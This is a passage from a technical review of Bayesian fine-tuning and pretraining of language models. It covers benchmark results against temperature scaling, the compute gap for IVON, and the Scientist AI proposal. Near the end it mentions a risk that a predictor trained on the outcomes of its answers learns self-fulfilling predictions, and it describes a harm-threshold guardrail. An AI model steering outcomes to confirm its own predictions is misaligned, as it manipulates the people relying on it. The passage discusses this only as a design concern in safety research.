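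IVON-LoRA's large λ serves the same purpose in a milder form. ScalaBL should be affected least, because it has only 456 random numbers in the whole 7B model. TFB has a sound connection to variational inference as an optimization method, but its σ measures how much noise the adapter can tolerate, not how much uncertainty the data leave about the weights. Shi and colleagues advise a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters, so the user still has to judge how much noise is right.

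## A 2026 benchmark of Bayesian fine-tuning against simple baselines

Most of the evidence for Bayesian adapters comes from their developers, and most of it uses the same six sets of questions and leaves out temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International built Bayesian Adaptation Gym to compare nine methods under the same conditions. On questions similar to the training data, temperature scaling was often about as good as the best Bayesian adapters. The Bayesian methods looked more useful when training examples were scarce and in some tests on unfamiliar inputs.

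### Nine methods, one set-up

The team fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion. They averaged results over four random seeds. The nine methods are ordinary LoRA fine-tuning without weight decay, the same with weight decay, temperature scaling applied to the plain adapter, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB. Methods that sample weights average ten predictions per question.

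The benchmark omits IVON-LoRA, so the main comparison of that method with BLoB and Laplace is still the one by its developers, Cong and colleagues. Four of the five people behind the benchmark also developed ScalaBL. This is a reason for caution where ScalaBL comes first, but it makes their favourable verdict on temperature scaling more credible.

Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code instead of tuning them again. This may have hurt TFB, whose noise level depends on its 0.3% tolerance for changes in NLL. They applied that tolerance to the training questions, where the NLL is close to zero after many passes through a small dataset, so a 0.3% change allows very little noise.

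### Headroom

Headroom is the difference between a model's performance before and after fine-tuning. These are the accuracies for the 8-billion-weight models, in percent:

| Dataset | Task | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| MathVerse | mathematics with diagrams | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| SLAKE | yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 78.9 | 89.2 |
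| Winogrande small | what a word refers to | 51.1 | 76.0 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | which of four formulas produced a plot | 67.3 | 96.6 |
| Circuit Logic | whether a circuit's output is true or false | 38.7 | 84.2 |

On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning adds at most 0.6 points. The paper's detailed results put accuracy at 91.2% both before and after fine-tuning, which would make the gain zero. The team found similarly little room for improvement on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, so four of the six datasets that most earlier papers used have this problem.

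Low headroom makes an evaluation less informative because an adapter's posterior describes uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. If the model could already answer the questions correctly before fine-tuning, every method has about the same accuracy, and the methods differ mainly in how much they reduce the overconfidence that fine-tuning caused. Temperature scaling can also reduce this overconfidence. Samplawski and colleagues call Bayesian adaptation in this situation "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

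The room for improvement also depends on the model. Llama 2 7B, which most of the earlier papers used, reached only about 69% on ARC-Challenge even after fine-tuning in the BLoB experiments. Some of these datasets may have been better tests when models were weaker.

The 45-point gain on Circuit Logic partly reflects a strangely low starting point. The pretrained model scored 38.7%, while guessing would give 50%. In another experiment on circuits, several fine-tuned models scored exactly 61.3% with every seed. Since 61.3 and 38.7 add up to 100, those models probably always gave the more common answer, and the pretrained model probably always gave the other one. Measured from 61.3%, fine-tuning adds 23 points, which still leaves much room for improvement.

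### Temperature scaling against Bayesian adapters

OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, has 4,957 training questions and another 500 for fitting the temperature. The NLLs on its test questions were:

| Model size | Plain | Temperature | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.213 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.785 | 0.909 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.637 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.535 |
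| 4 billion | 0.613 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.429 |
| 8 billion | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.268 |
| 14 billion | 0.281 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.134 | 0.188 |

Temperature scaling and BLoB were within 0.005 nats of each other on all but the smallest model. Temperature scaling beat TFB at every size, but ScalaBL was slightly ahead of it on the three largest models, by 0.007 to 0.024 nats. The ECE of plain fine-tuning fell from 20.9% on the smallest model to 4.6% on the largest, so larger models had less overconfidence to correct.

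BLoB did better on the two ARC sets, which have fewer training questions. On models with up to 8 billion weights, its NLL was 0.015 to 0.158 nats lower than temperature scaling's. This advantage mostly shrank as model size increased, and at 14 billion weights temperature scaling had the lower NLL on both sets.

Unlike temperature scaling, a method that changes training can improve accuracy. On MathVerse, plain fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for ScalaBL and 56.9% for BLoB. The dataset therefore seemed to leave little room for improvement partly because plain fine-tuning did poorly. ScalaBL also had a lower NLL than temperature scaling (1.07 against 1.14).

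As in earlier studies, Laplace was poorly calibrated on easy questions, and the problem grew with model size. Its ECE on ARC-Easy was 5.0% with the smallest model and 40.8% with the largest. The largest model answered 97.2% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its calibration error was underconfidence. On Winogrande, however, Laplace was among the best methods.

### Why more data shrinks the benefit

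Winogrande comes in several sizes that share one test set, so the team could vary the amount of training data and keep the task the same. These are the NLLs for the 8-billion-weight model. Every run had 5,000 steps of four questions each, so the number of passes through the data also varied:

| Training questions | Passes | Plain | Temperature | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
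| 160 | 125 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.803 |
| 640 | 31 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.356 | 0.390 |

With 160 questions, BLoB's NLL was 2.3 nats lower than that of plain fine-tuning. With 10,234 questions, the difference was 0.006 nats, and ScalaBL was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

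A coin example shows why this should happen. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the point estimate for heads is 70%. With a uniform prior, the posterior has a mean of 66.7% and a standard deviation of 13 points. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the point estimate is still 70%, but the posterior mean is 69.996% and the standard deviation is less than half a point. Averaging over the posterior therefore changes the prediction by 3.3 points in the first case and 0.004 points in the second. When the data leave little uncertainty, averaging over the posterior gives almost the same prediction as the point estimate.

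The coin explains only part of the table. Some of the benefit at small sizes comes from repairing avoidable overfitting, since plain fine-tuning made 125 passes through the 160 questions but only two through the 10,234. Separating the two effects would require varying the amount of data while keeping the number of passes the same, or stopping each run at its best point.

Circuit Logic gives similar results with 10,000 training examples. On the 8-billion-weight model, plain fine-tuning had an NLL of 0.294, compared with 0.311 for BLoB and 0.356 for ScalaBL. BLoB was worse than plain fine-tuning on all four model sizes tested. Bayesian methods therefore need a small training set as well as high headroom to be worthwhile.

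Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL with 160 and 640 Winogrande questions, but Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 additional labelled questions. That advantage is unrealistic, because anyone who had that many would train on them. Somebody with 160 questions in total could hold back perhaps 30 to fit the temperature, and Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that fitting a temperature on 13 examples made every method worse.

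The additional questions also seem to differ from the test questions. With 10,234 training questions, temperature scaling slightly worsened the test NLL at all five model sizes. A proper fit cannot worsen the NLL on the questions used for fitting, because a temperature of 1 would leave the model unchanged, so the chosen temperatures must have suited those questions better than the test questions.

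On the smallest model, BLoB hardly learned the task. After training on 640 questions, it got 50.1% right, about the same as guessing, while plain fine-tuning got 57.4%. But because BLoB gave each answer a probability of about 50%, its ECE was only 1.6%, and its NLL was 0.69, compared with 3.98 for plain fine-tuning. The calibration results therefore need to be read alongside accuracy.

### Memory and speed

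The benchmark runs the ten posterior samples one after another, so the sampling methods needed no more memory than a plain adapter but took much longer to generate answers. The sampling methods ran at similar speeds, so ScalaBL's very small number of extra parameters brought no visible advantage here. Laplace avoids repeated runs but was still slower than a plain adapter. It also needed far more memory than any other method, and the gap widened with model size.

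Training was less of an obstacle. Most runs took between 5 and 20 minutes, depending on the method, model and dataset.

### Noisy scans and redrawn circuits

More training data settles only the questions it bears on. Ten thousand more mushrooms whose cap and smell agree would still leave the prediction for the odd red mushroom at 50%. If weight posteriors capture this kind of uncertainty, their advantage should last longer on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones as training data grows.

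The team tested this with SLAKE, which has 1,681 training questions about X-rays and other medical scans. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, they measured the entropy of the wrong predictions, which is zero when one answer gets 100% and 0.69 when both answers get 50%. Entropy stayed low with plain fine-tuning. It was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace, but it was also much higher with temperature scaling.

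This is a weak test of whether a model detects noise in an image, because lowering confidence equally on every image would have the same effect. A better test would measure how much further each method's confidence falls as the noise increases, or whether its uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

The Circuit Logic experiments provide better evidence for Bayesian fine-tuning. The same problem can appear as a circuit diagram or as a logical formula, so the team trained on one form and tested on the other. BLoB had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in five of eight comparisons, including all four with the 4- and 8-billion-weight models. When the 8-billion-weight model was trained on formulas and tested on diagrams, BLoB got 74.0% right with an NLL of 0.583, while temperature scaling got 64.5% right with an NLL of 0.625. Much of the improvement in NLL seems to come from better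 mean weights or from averaging, since accuracy rose as well. On the form used for training, however, BLoB did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

The advantage did not extend to exam questions. Samplawski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on OpenBookQA and tested it on five MMLU subjects. Of the nine methods, temperature scaling had the lowest NLL in computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics, while ScalaBL had the lowest in biology. The team considers this a poor test because the results depend mostly on knowledge acquired before fine-tuning. Still, earlier papers used this kind of test to argue that Bayesian adapters handle unfamiliar questions well.

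### Choosing which examples to label

The strongest argument for Bayesian fine-tuning over temperature scaling is that a weight posterior contains information that a single temperature cannot provide. Different weight settings drawn from the posterior can give different predictions, and these differences indicate where another label would be useful. A single model's uncertainty doesn't distinguish a question it could learn to answer from one that nobody can answer reliably.

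A score called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) measures this. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the odd red mushroom, setting A gives a 98% chance that it is poisonous and setting B gives 2%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, but each setting alone has an entropy of only about 0.10. The BALD score is therefore about 0.6, and labelling this mushroom would nearly settle which setting is right. If a species is poisonous half the time for reasons unrelated to cap or smell, and both settings give it 50%, the averaged prediction is the same, but the BALD score is zero because one more label would not help choose between the settings.

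Samplawski and colleagues used such scores for active learning. They first fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight vision-language model on ten labelled examples from SymbolicRegressionQA. They then scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples, added labels for the ten with the highest scores, and trained again from scratch. The score was predictive entropy for methods without samples and BALD for the Bayesian methods.

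All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had better NLL in this test. ScalaBL did best, and deep ensembles and TFB also did well, while BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. The team suspects that Laplace cannot estimate the curvature reliably from so few examples. They attribute ScalaBL's success to its small number of random variables, which may prevent overfitting. The ranking was very different with all 10,000 training examples. ScalaBL then had the highest NLL of the nine methods, 0.141, and temperature scaling had the lowest, 0.090.

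The team sees active learning as a stronger case for Bayesian adaptation than the older tests, but the experiment doesn't show that using disagreement to select examples led to better ones. Each method trained on the examples it selected, and several of the Bayesian methods already have a much better NLL than plain fine-tuning when training data are scarce. They would probably have come out ahead with randomly chosen examples too, but the paper doesn't describe that comparison. A convincing test would train every method on the same examples, once chosen by BALD and once at random.

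Choosing the next experiment is a similar problem. *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to predict how good each candidate will be, and uses the model's uncertainty to help choose which one to try. The model's adapters are point estimates, and only its final layer has a distribution over its weights. Even where disagreement is useful, it may not require a posterior over all the adapter weights.

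### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A second group has rerun part of the benchmark. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling*, used the same code for all nine methods, with four seeds and models of 4 billion weights. The NLLs were close to the original ones:

| Method | OpenBookQA: benchmark | Rerun | SLAKE: benchmark | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.278 |
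| BLoB | 0.294 | 0.299 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| ScalaBL | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.254 |

The three methods are practically tied on OpenBookQA, and BLoB has a small advantage on SLAKE, which has more room for improvement and less training data. The rerun confirms that the results are reproducible, but it would not reveal a mistake in the implementation because it uses the same code.

Sahin and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds random noise after every training step so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at one point. To limit the effect of rare, very large gradient errors, the method takes a kind of median of three gradient estimates and lets a fourth shift that median by a limited amount. Its NLL was 0.264 on OpenBookQA and 0.254 on SLAKE, which is 0.029 and 0.024 nats lower than with temperature scaling. It also had the highest accuracy of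 all the methods on both datasets. Better approximations of the posterior may therefore still bring small gains, though no outside group has tested this method.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for temperature scaling in *Bayesian-LoRA*. On Winogrande small with Llama 2 7B, temperature scaling and Laplace both reduced ECE, but by less than their own method, which takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA. This does not contradict the benchmark, since Winogrande small combines moderate headroom with only 640 training questions. However, the method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they used an older model.

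Other recent papers mostly compare Bayesian methods with each other. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) found that BLoB was better calibrated than the paper's own method but less accurate on almost all tasks. In *C-LoRA* (2025), Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues made the adapter's noise depend on the question. They tested this with Llama 2 7B on the six usual datasets, mainly against a point estimate, dropout, ensembles, Laplace and BLoB. They trained their own method for 1,500 steps on five of the datasets and the baselines for 5,000, but they chose checkpoints using held-out data, which should limit the effect of overfitting. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) again trained for 5,000 steps of four questions each, the schedule that led to severe overfitting on small datasets.

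*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) provides an outside test of IVON-LoRA, but on scientific models rather than language models. It compared IVON-LoRA with a newer method that randomizes the attention step during prediction. The newer method gave narrower prediction intervals in every run. Whether IVON-LoRA would beat temperature scaling on language tasks with high headroom remains untested.

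## How far Bayesian training is from the largest models

Teams have fitted Bayesian adapters to models with up to 32 billion weights, but only after standard pretraining. The largest model trained from scratch with a Bayesian method is still the 773-million-weight GPT-2 that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON in 2024. The largest known training run used about two million times as much computation. Nobody knows whether IVON would match standard optimizers at that scale, and standard training has improved since 2024.

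### Two million times as much computation

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, with about two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to compute the gradient. The largest IVON run therefore took about 6 × 773 million weights × 49.2 billion tokens = 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, could do that in just under a week at 40% of its peak speed.

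Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the same quantity for well-known models. The last column divides each estimate by the figure for the IVON run:

| Training run | Date | Operations | Multiple of the IVON run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (board games) | December 2017 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 with IVON | 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| RoBERTa Large (language) | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 37 |
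| OpenAI Five (a video game) | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 290 |
| Grok 4 (language) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 million |

Epoch AI gives only a very loose upper limit of 10²³ operations for training the original GPT-2 from 2019. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, so training it on as much text as the IVON model would take about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly twice as many as the IVON run.

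xAI's Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI expects its most certain compute estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth and its least certain ones within a factor of 30. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, the gap would still be about 73,000-fold.

Bayesian training lags the largest models by somewhere between seven and ten years. The lower figure comes from RoBERTa Large, which by July 2019, more than seven years ago, had already used 37 times as much computation as the IVON run. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's finding that the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the 2.2-million-fold difference between the IVON run and Grok 4 amounts to nine years of growth, and Grok 4 is itself more than a year old. This estimate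 is rougher because it extends the trend to years before 2020.

The gap also widens every year that nobody trains a larger model with IVON. If the computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, the gap grows 25-fold in two years. The growth is not perfectly steady. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, but expected the next flagship model to take more again.

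### What Bayesian training has produced so far

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have released a larger language model trained from scratch with a variational objective or any other method that aims at a posterior over the weights. The one published follow-up to the GPT-2 runs, by Daheim and colleagues in 2025, used the 125-million-weight model and about a sixth of the computation.

The models in fine-tuning papers are much bigger. IVON's developers have fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, and other teams have put variational adapters on models with 14 and 32 billion weights. But these are the sizes of the frozen base models, which others had already trained in the standard way. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens. A typical adapter run has 5,000 steps of four questions each. If each question has 100 tokens, the Bayesian training uses 2 million tokens, about a millionth of the model's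 total.

Even when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of DeBERTaV3, an older language model with 440 million of them, they again started from weights that AdamW had produced.

To merge fine-tuned models, Shen and colleagues needed the curvature at both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights. The models had not been pretrained with IVON, so they had to calculate the curvature at the pretrained weights with another method. They expect merging to work better when IVON is used for pretraining too. Pretraining with IVON should also help with priors for fine-tuning. BLoB's prior has a single width, chosen by the user, for all the entries of its random matrix. A model pretrained with IVON would have a measured width for every weight, and fine-tuning could start from those. These possible benefits are a good reason to want Bayesian pretraining, though nobody has tested how large they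 would be.

### Muon and better-tuned baselines

Matching AdamW was a stronger result in early 2024 than it is now. Late that year, Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, an optimizer developed through a public contest to train the smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

AdamW adjusts every weight separately, whereas Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix, then rescales this matrix so that the update is equally large in each of its independent directions. For example, if a 2 by 2 momentum matrix has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon replaces both numbers with 1. Without this step, the weights would barely move in the second direction. A few matrix multiplications approximate the step well. Muon also keeps only one running average per weight, while AdamW and IVON keep two, so IVON now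 uses more memory than the best alternative.

In July 2025, less than a year after Muon first appeared in the contest, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that it had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon. About 32 billion of the weights are active for any one token, so the run took around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 13,000 times as many as the largest IVON run. In January 2026, researchers proposed variance-adaptive versions of Muon, which also take into account how much recent gradients have varied, so adapting to noisy gradients evidently does not require a distribution over the weights.

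AdamW is better than many comparisons had suggested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a 2025 study, tuned eleven optimizers with equal care and found that the usual AdamW baseline was under-tuned. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the step size in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best new optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at that size, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. Shen and colleagues copied their AdamW settings from the paper that introduced Sophia, another optimizer, so their baseline may have had similar room for improvement.

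On the largest model, IVON's lead over AdamW was a little over a quarter of what AdamW gained when the model grew from 355 to 773 million weights, which took 2.2 times as much computation. At that rate, AdamW would need about 25% more computation to match IVON. But the IVON runs also took about a fifth longer, which cancels nearly all of that advantage.

A 25% saving is also small compared with the general pace of improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. The estimates are about three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, the whole field achieves a 25% saving in two to three months.

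The IVON runs also used an old model design and dataset. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Their baseline was the GPT-2 design trained on OpenWebText, which Shen and colleagues also used. At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvements to the model by 2025 had the same effect as 3.7 times as much computation, and the improvements to the data had the same effect as 12 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would equal about 44 times as much computation. The scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for larger models.

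That independence is mildly encouraging for IVON's results, because a gain measured on old data may well hold on new data. It is less clear whether the gain would hold after the changes to the model recipe, because those changes include a new optimizer.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

Recent figures from the companies with the largest models show that the baseline is changing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that developers use this measure for shared safety standards. The measure is NLL per token, which was also used to compare IVON with AdamW.

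Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast after February 2026, at a rate of 0.156 a year. This means the probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at a rate of 17% a year in the second.

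The cause of the jump is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of it has an ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An unusually slow period before the jump makes the later pace look more dramatic.

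There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, and the published figures may not correct for the change. The held-out sample is small too. Mowshowitz still thinks the shape of the curve is unlikely to be an artifact. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

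The fall in loss could have come from larger runs, better recipes or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that OpenAI plotted loss against time and says he would like to see it plotted against training computation. Without that plot, we cannot tell how much each contributed. Larger runs would widen the gap in scale between IVON's experiments and the largest models, while better recipes would raise the standard that a Bayesian optimizer has to meet at any scale. Either way, IVON's 2024 tie with AdamW on GPT-2 is now a weaker result.

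### Is only investment missing?

On an optimistic reading, the GPT-2 runs show that IVON can match standard training with about the same compute, and a larger run needs only funding. There is a good argument for the claim about compute. The time IVON spends drawing random weights does not grow with the amount of text per step. The GPT-2 runs processed about half a million tokens per step and large runs process many millions, so drawing weights should take up a smaller share of the total time in large runs.

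Using more chips could also reduce the noise in IVON's curvature estimates, because each chip can draw its own random weights and the results can be averaged. Shen and colleagues found training stable with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and is common in large runs. IVON's lead was larger on the two bigger models than on the smallest.

The part about performance is much weaker. If carefully tuned rivals to AdamW lose most of their advantage as models grow from 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, IVON could easily lose most of its lead too. Results from three models, each trained once per optimizer, cannot rule this out.

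IVON also has its own difficulty with very large datasets. The width σ of its Gaussians is inversely proportional to the square root of λ, which ordinary variational inference sets to the number of training examples. In the 2025 rerun of GPT-2, λ was 10 billion and σ started at about 0.0003. With λ set to match a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, σ would start at about 0.000008, 39 times narrower. This narrowing causes two problems.

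1. Because IVON estimates curvature by dividing the gradient times the random displacement by σ², and a typical displacement is as large as σ, the noise in the estimate is about the gradient divided by σ. Making σ 39 times smaller makes the noise 39 times larger, while the curvature itself stays the same. For gradients of the same size, IVON would have to average over 1,500 times as many draws to get an equally good estimate.
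2. Around 0.02, a typical size for a weight in a language model, neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 are 0.00012 apart. If the chip stores the drawn weights in this format, a displacement of 0.000008 will usually disappear in rounding. The network would then run with its mean weights, and the estimate would no longer measure anything.

The obvious remedy, keeping λ at 10 billion, would count each of the 15 trillion tokens as only 1/1,500 of an example. The Gaussians would then be far wider than under Bayes' rule, whereas a cold posterior is narrower. This might train a model well, but the widths would be a poor measure of how much uncertainty the data leave.

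Other problems may show up only in a large run. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of better model recipes was to make large amounts of computation usable at all, because gradients explode or vanish and memory runs out as models grow. Engineers have spent years removing such obstacles for AdamW, and more recently for Muon, but they have hardly begun for IVON. The optimists are right that investment is missing, but a tie on a small model does not show what that investment would achieve.

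Muon's history suggests why the investment has not come. Its users expected to reach the same loss with less computation, and within a year a company had taken the risk of training a trillion-weight model with it. IVON offers roughly equal loss for equal computation, along with uncertainty estimates that matter least in pretraining, where data are plentiful. Those benefits give a company little reason to take the same risk. I think the sceptical reading is better for now, because the GPT-2 runs show that variational training can work on a language model of moderate size but give very little indication of how it would compare with current recipes on a large one.

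### An experiment that would decide

Answering the question would not be especially expensive. Someone would have to train a modern model design on modern data at five sizes, say 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion weights, with one run each for IVON, AdamW and Muon at each size. All three optimizers would get the same tuning budget on the small models, and a rule fixed in advance would set their hyperparameters for the larger ones. Repeating the small runs with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The comparison should use equal training time on the same hardware, so that the time IVON spends sampling weights counts against it.

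The key measure is the computation that tuned Muon or AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation that IVON needs. If this ratio stays at one or above as the models grow, that would support the claim that Bayesian deep learning is catching up. If it starts above one but falls steadily, dropping below one by 8 billion weights, the tie on GPT-2 was due to small models and an old baseline. The team should also report the loss with posterior averaging, because results from the mean weights alone cannot show whether the Gaussians are useful.

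At 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, the 8-billion-weight run would take 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, 34 times as many as the largest IVON run so far and about 1/65,000 of the number used to train Grok 4. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need around 5,300 hours, which would cost roughly $11,000 at $2 an hour. All fifteen main runs together would cost a little over $40,000, before tuning and repeats. A university group could afford this, so cost alone does not explain why nobody has published such a comparison. The trend across five sizes would still have to be extrapolated a long way to reach the largest models, but it would be a much better basis for extrapolation than three GPT-2 runs.

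## The kind of Bayesian inference Scientist AI requires

Scientist AI needs a distribution over explanations of the world. A larger IVON run would produce a distribution over a language model's weights, which would contribute only a little to that goal. The closest existing work trains language models to sample chains of reasoning in proportion to their probability. Researchers have scaled this approach from models with 6 billion weights in 2023 to models with 235 billion in 2026, though the largest runs use it to solve mathematics problems rather than to explain data.

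### Theories first, then answers

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide Scientist AI into a world model, which generates causal theories, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories.

The world model should generate each theory in proportion to its posterior probability. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose one theory holds that red-capped mushrooms are poisonous, and another holds that bitter-smelling ones are. If the second takes three more bits, its prior is an eighth of the first one's. Red caps and bitter smells always occurred together in the data, so both theories fit equally well, and their posterior probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. For a red-capped mushroom with a mild smell, the first theory gives a 98% chance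 of poison and the second gives 2%. The average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is about 87%.

Scientist AI averages over theories for safety. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a system that settles on a single theory may miss the danger.

Nobody can list all possible theories and average over them for every question. The inference machine is therefore a neural network that learns to approximate the averages in advance, a technique called amortized inference. It can train on examples simulated from the world model's theories, so computing power limits its accuracy more than data does. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code even though playing it well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules.

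The comparison with AlphaGo leaves out Scientist AI's hardest step, which is learning its theories from data. Programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this approach has generally worked less well when the world model has to be learned. It also acknowledges that researchers had so far sampled theories this way only in narrow domains, where the descriptions were short enough for a small network to generate.

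### Statements that are true or false

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reworks the design around a Predictor and an Explainer. Every question now concerns statements that are either true or false, such as "it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

Before training, a step called contextualization turns the data into such statements. A direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem becomes a fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody made a claim. If a field guide calls a mushroom species poisonous, the record states only that the guide did so, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the species is poisonous. This is meant to let the system learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for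 it.

The Predictor's output Q(y | x) should approximate the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x contains the conditions given in the query, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is a prior that favours short causal models.

The Explainer proposes further statements that would help answer the query. Suppose the query is whether the species is poisonous, and the Explainer proposes the statement that the guide's author tested it. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 30%. It puts the probability that the species is poisonous at 95% if the author tested it and 40% otherwise, so the overall probability is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40% = 56.5%. With many proposed statements, the system draws truth values at random and averages the results. Like posterior averaging over weights, this takes several runs of the network for every answer, but here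 the weights stay the same and the assumptions about the world change between draws.

For each record that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include x itself among its proposals. This also trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims that nobody has checked directly are true.

The training objective must be zero when Q equals P_n on every query, and positive otherwise. Standard training has no such unique solution, as settings A and B in the mushroom example showed. IVON's objective does not lead to the exact posterior either, because its minimum is only the best Gaussian approximation. Bengio and colleagues require this property but do not give a complete formula for an objective that has it.

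They also require that training never reward a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, because it could then learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Separate code uses the Predictor as a guardrail to decide which answers to release, comparing the log-odds of harm with and without each answer. If releasing an answer would raise the estimated probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

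The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Among randomly initialized Predictors with about the same loss, some share is dangerous, and training can multiply this share by some factor. The chance is at most the largest such share times the largest such factor. If the largest share were one in a million and the largest factor were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Neither the share nor the factor can be computed directly in practice, and the arguments that both are small are informal.

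None of this depends on a distribution over weights. A language model trained on human text with IVON learns to imitate that text just as one trained with AdamW does, and imitation is one of the things Scientist AI should avoid.

### Epistemic caution

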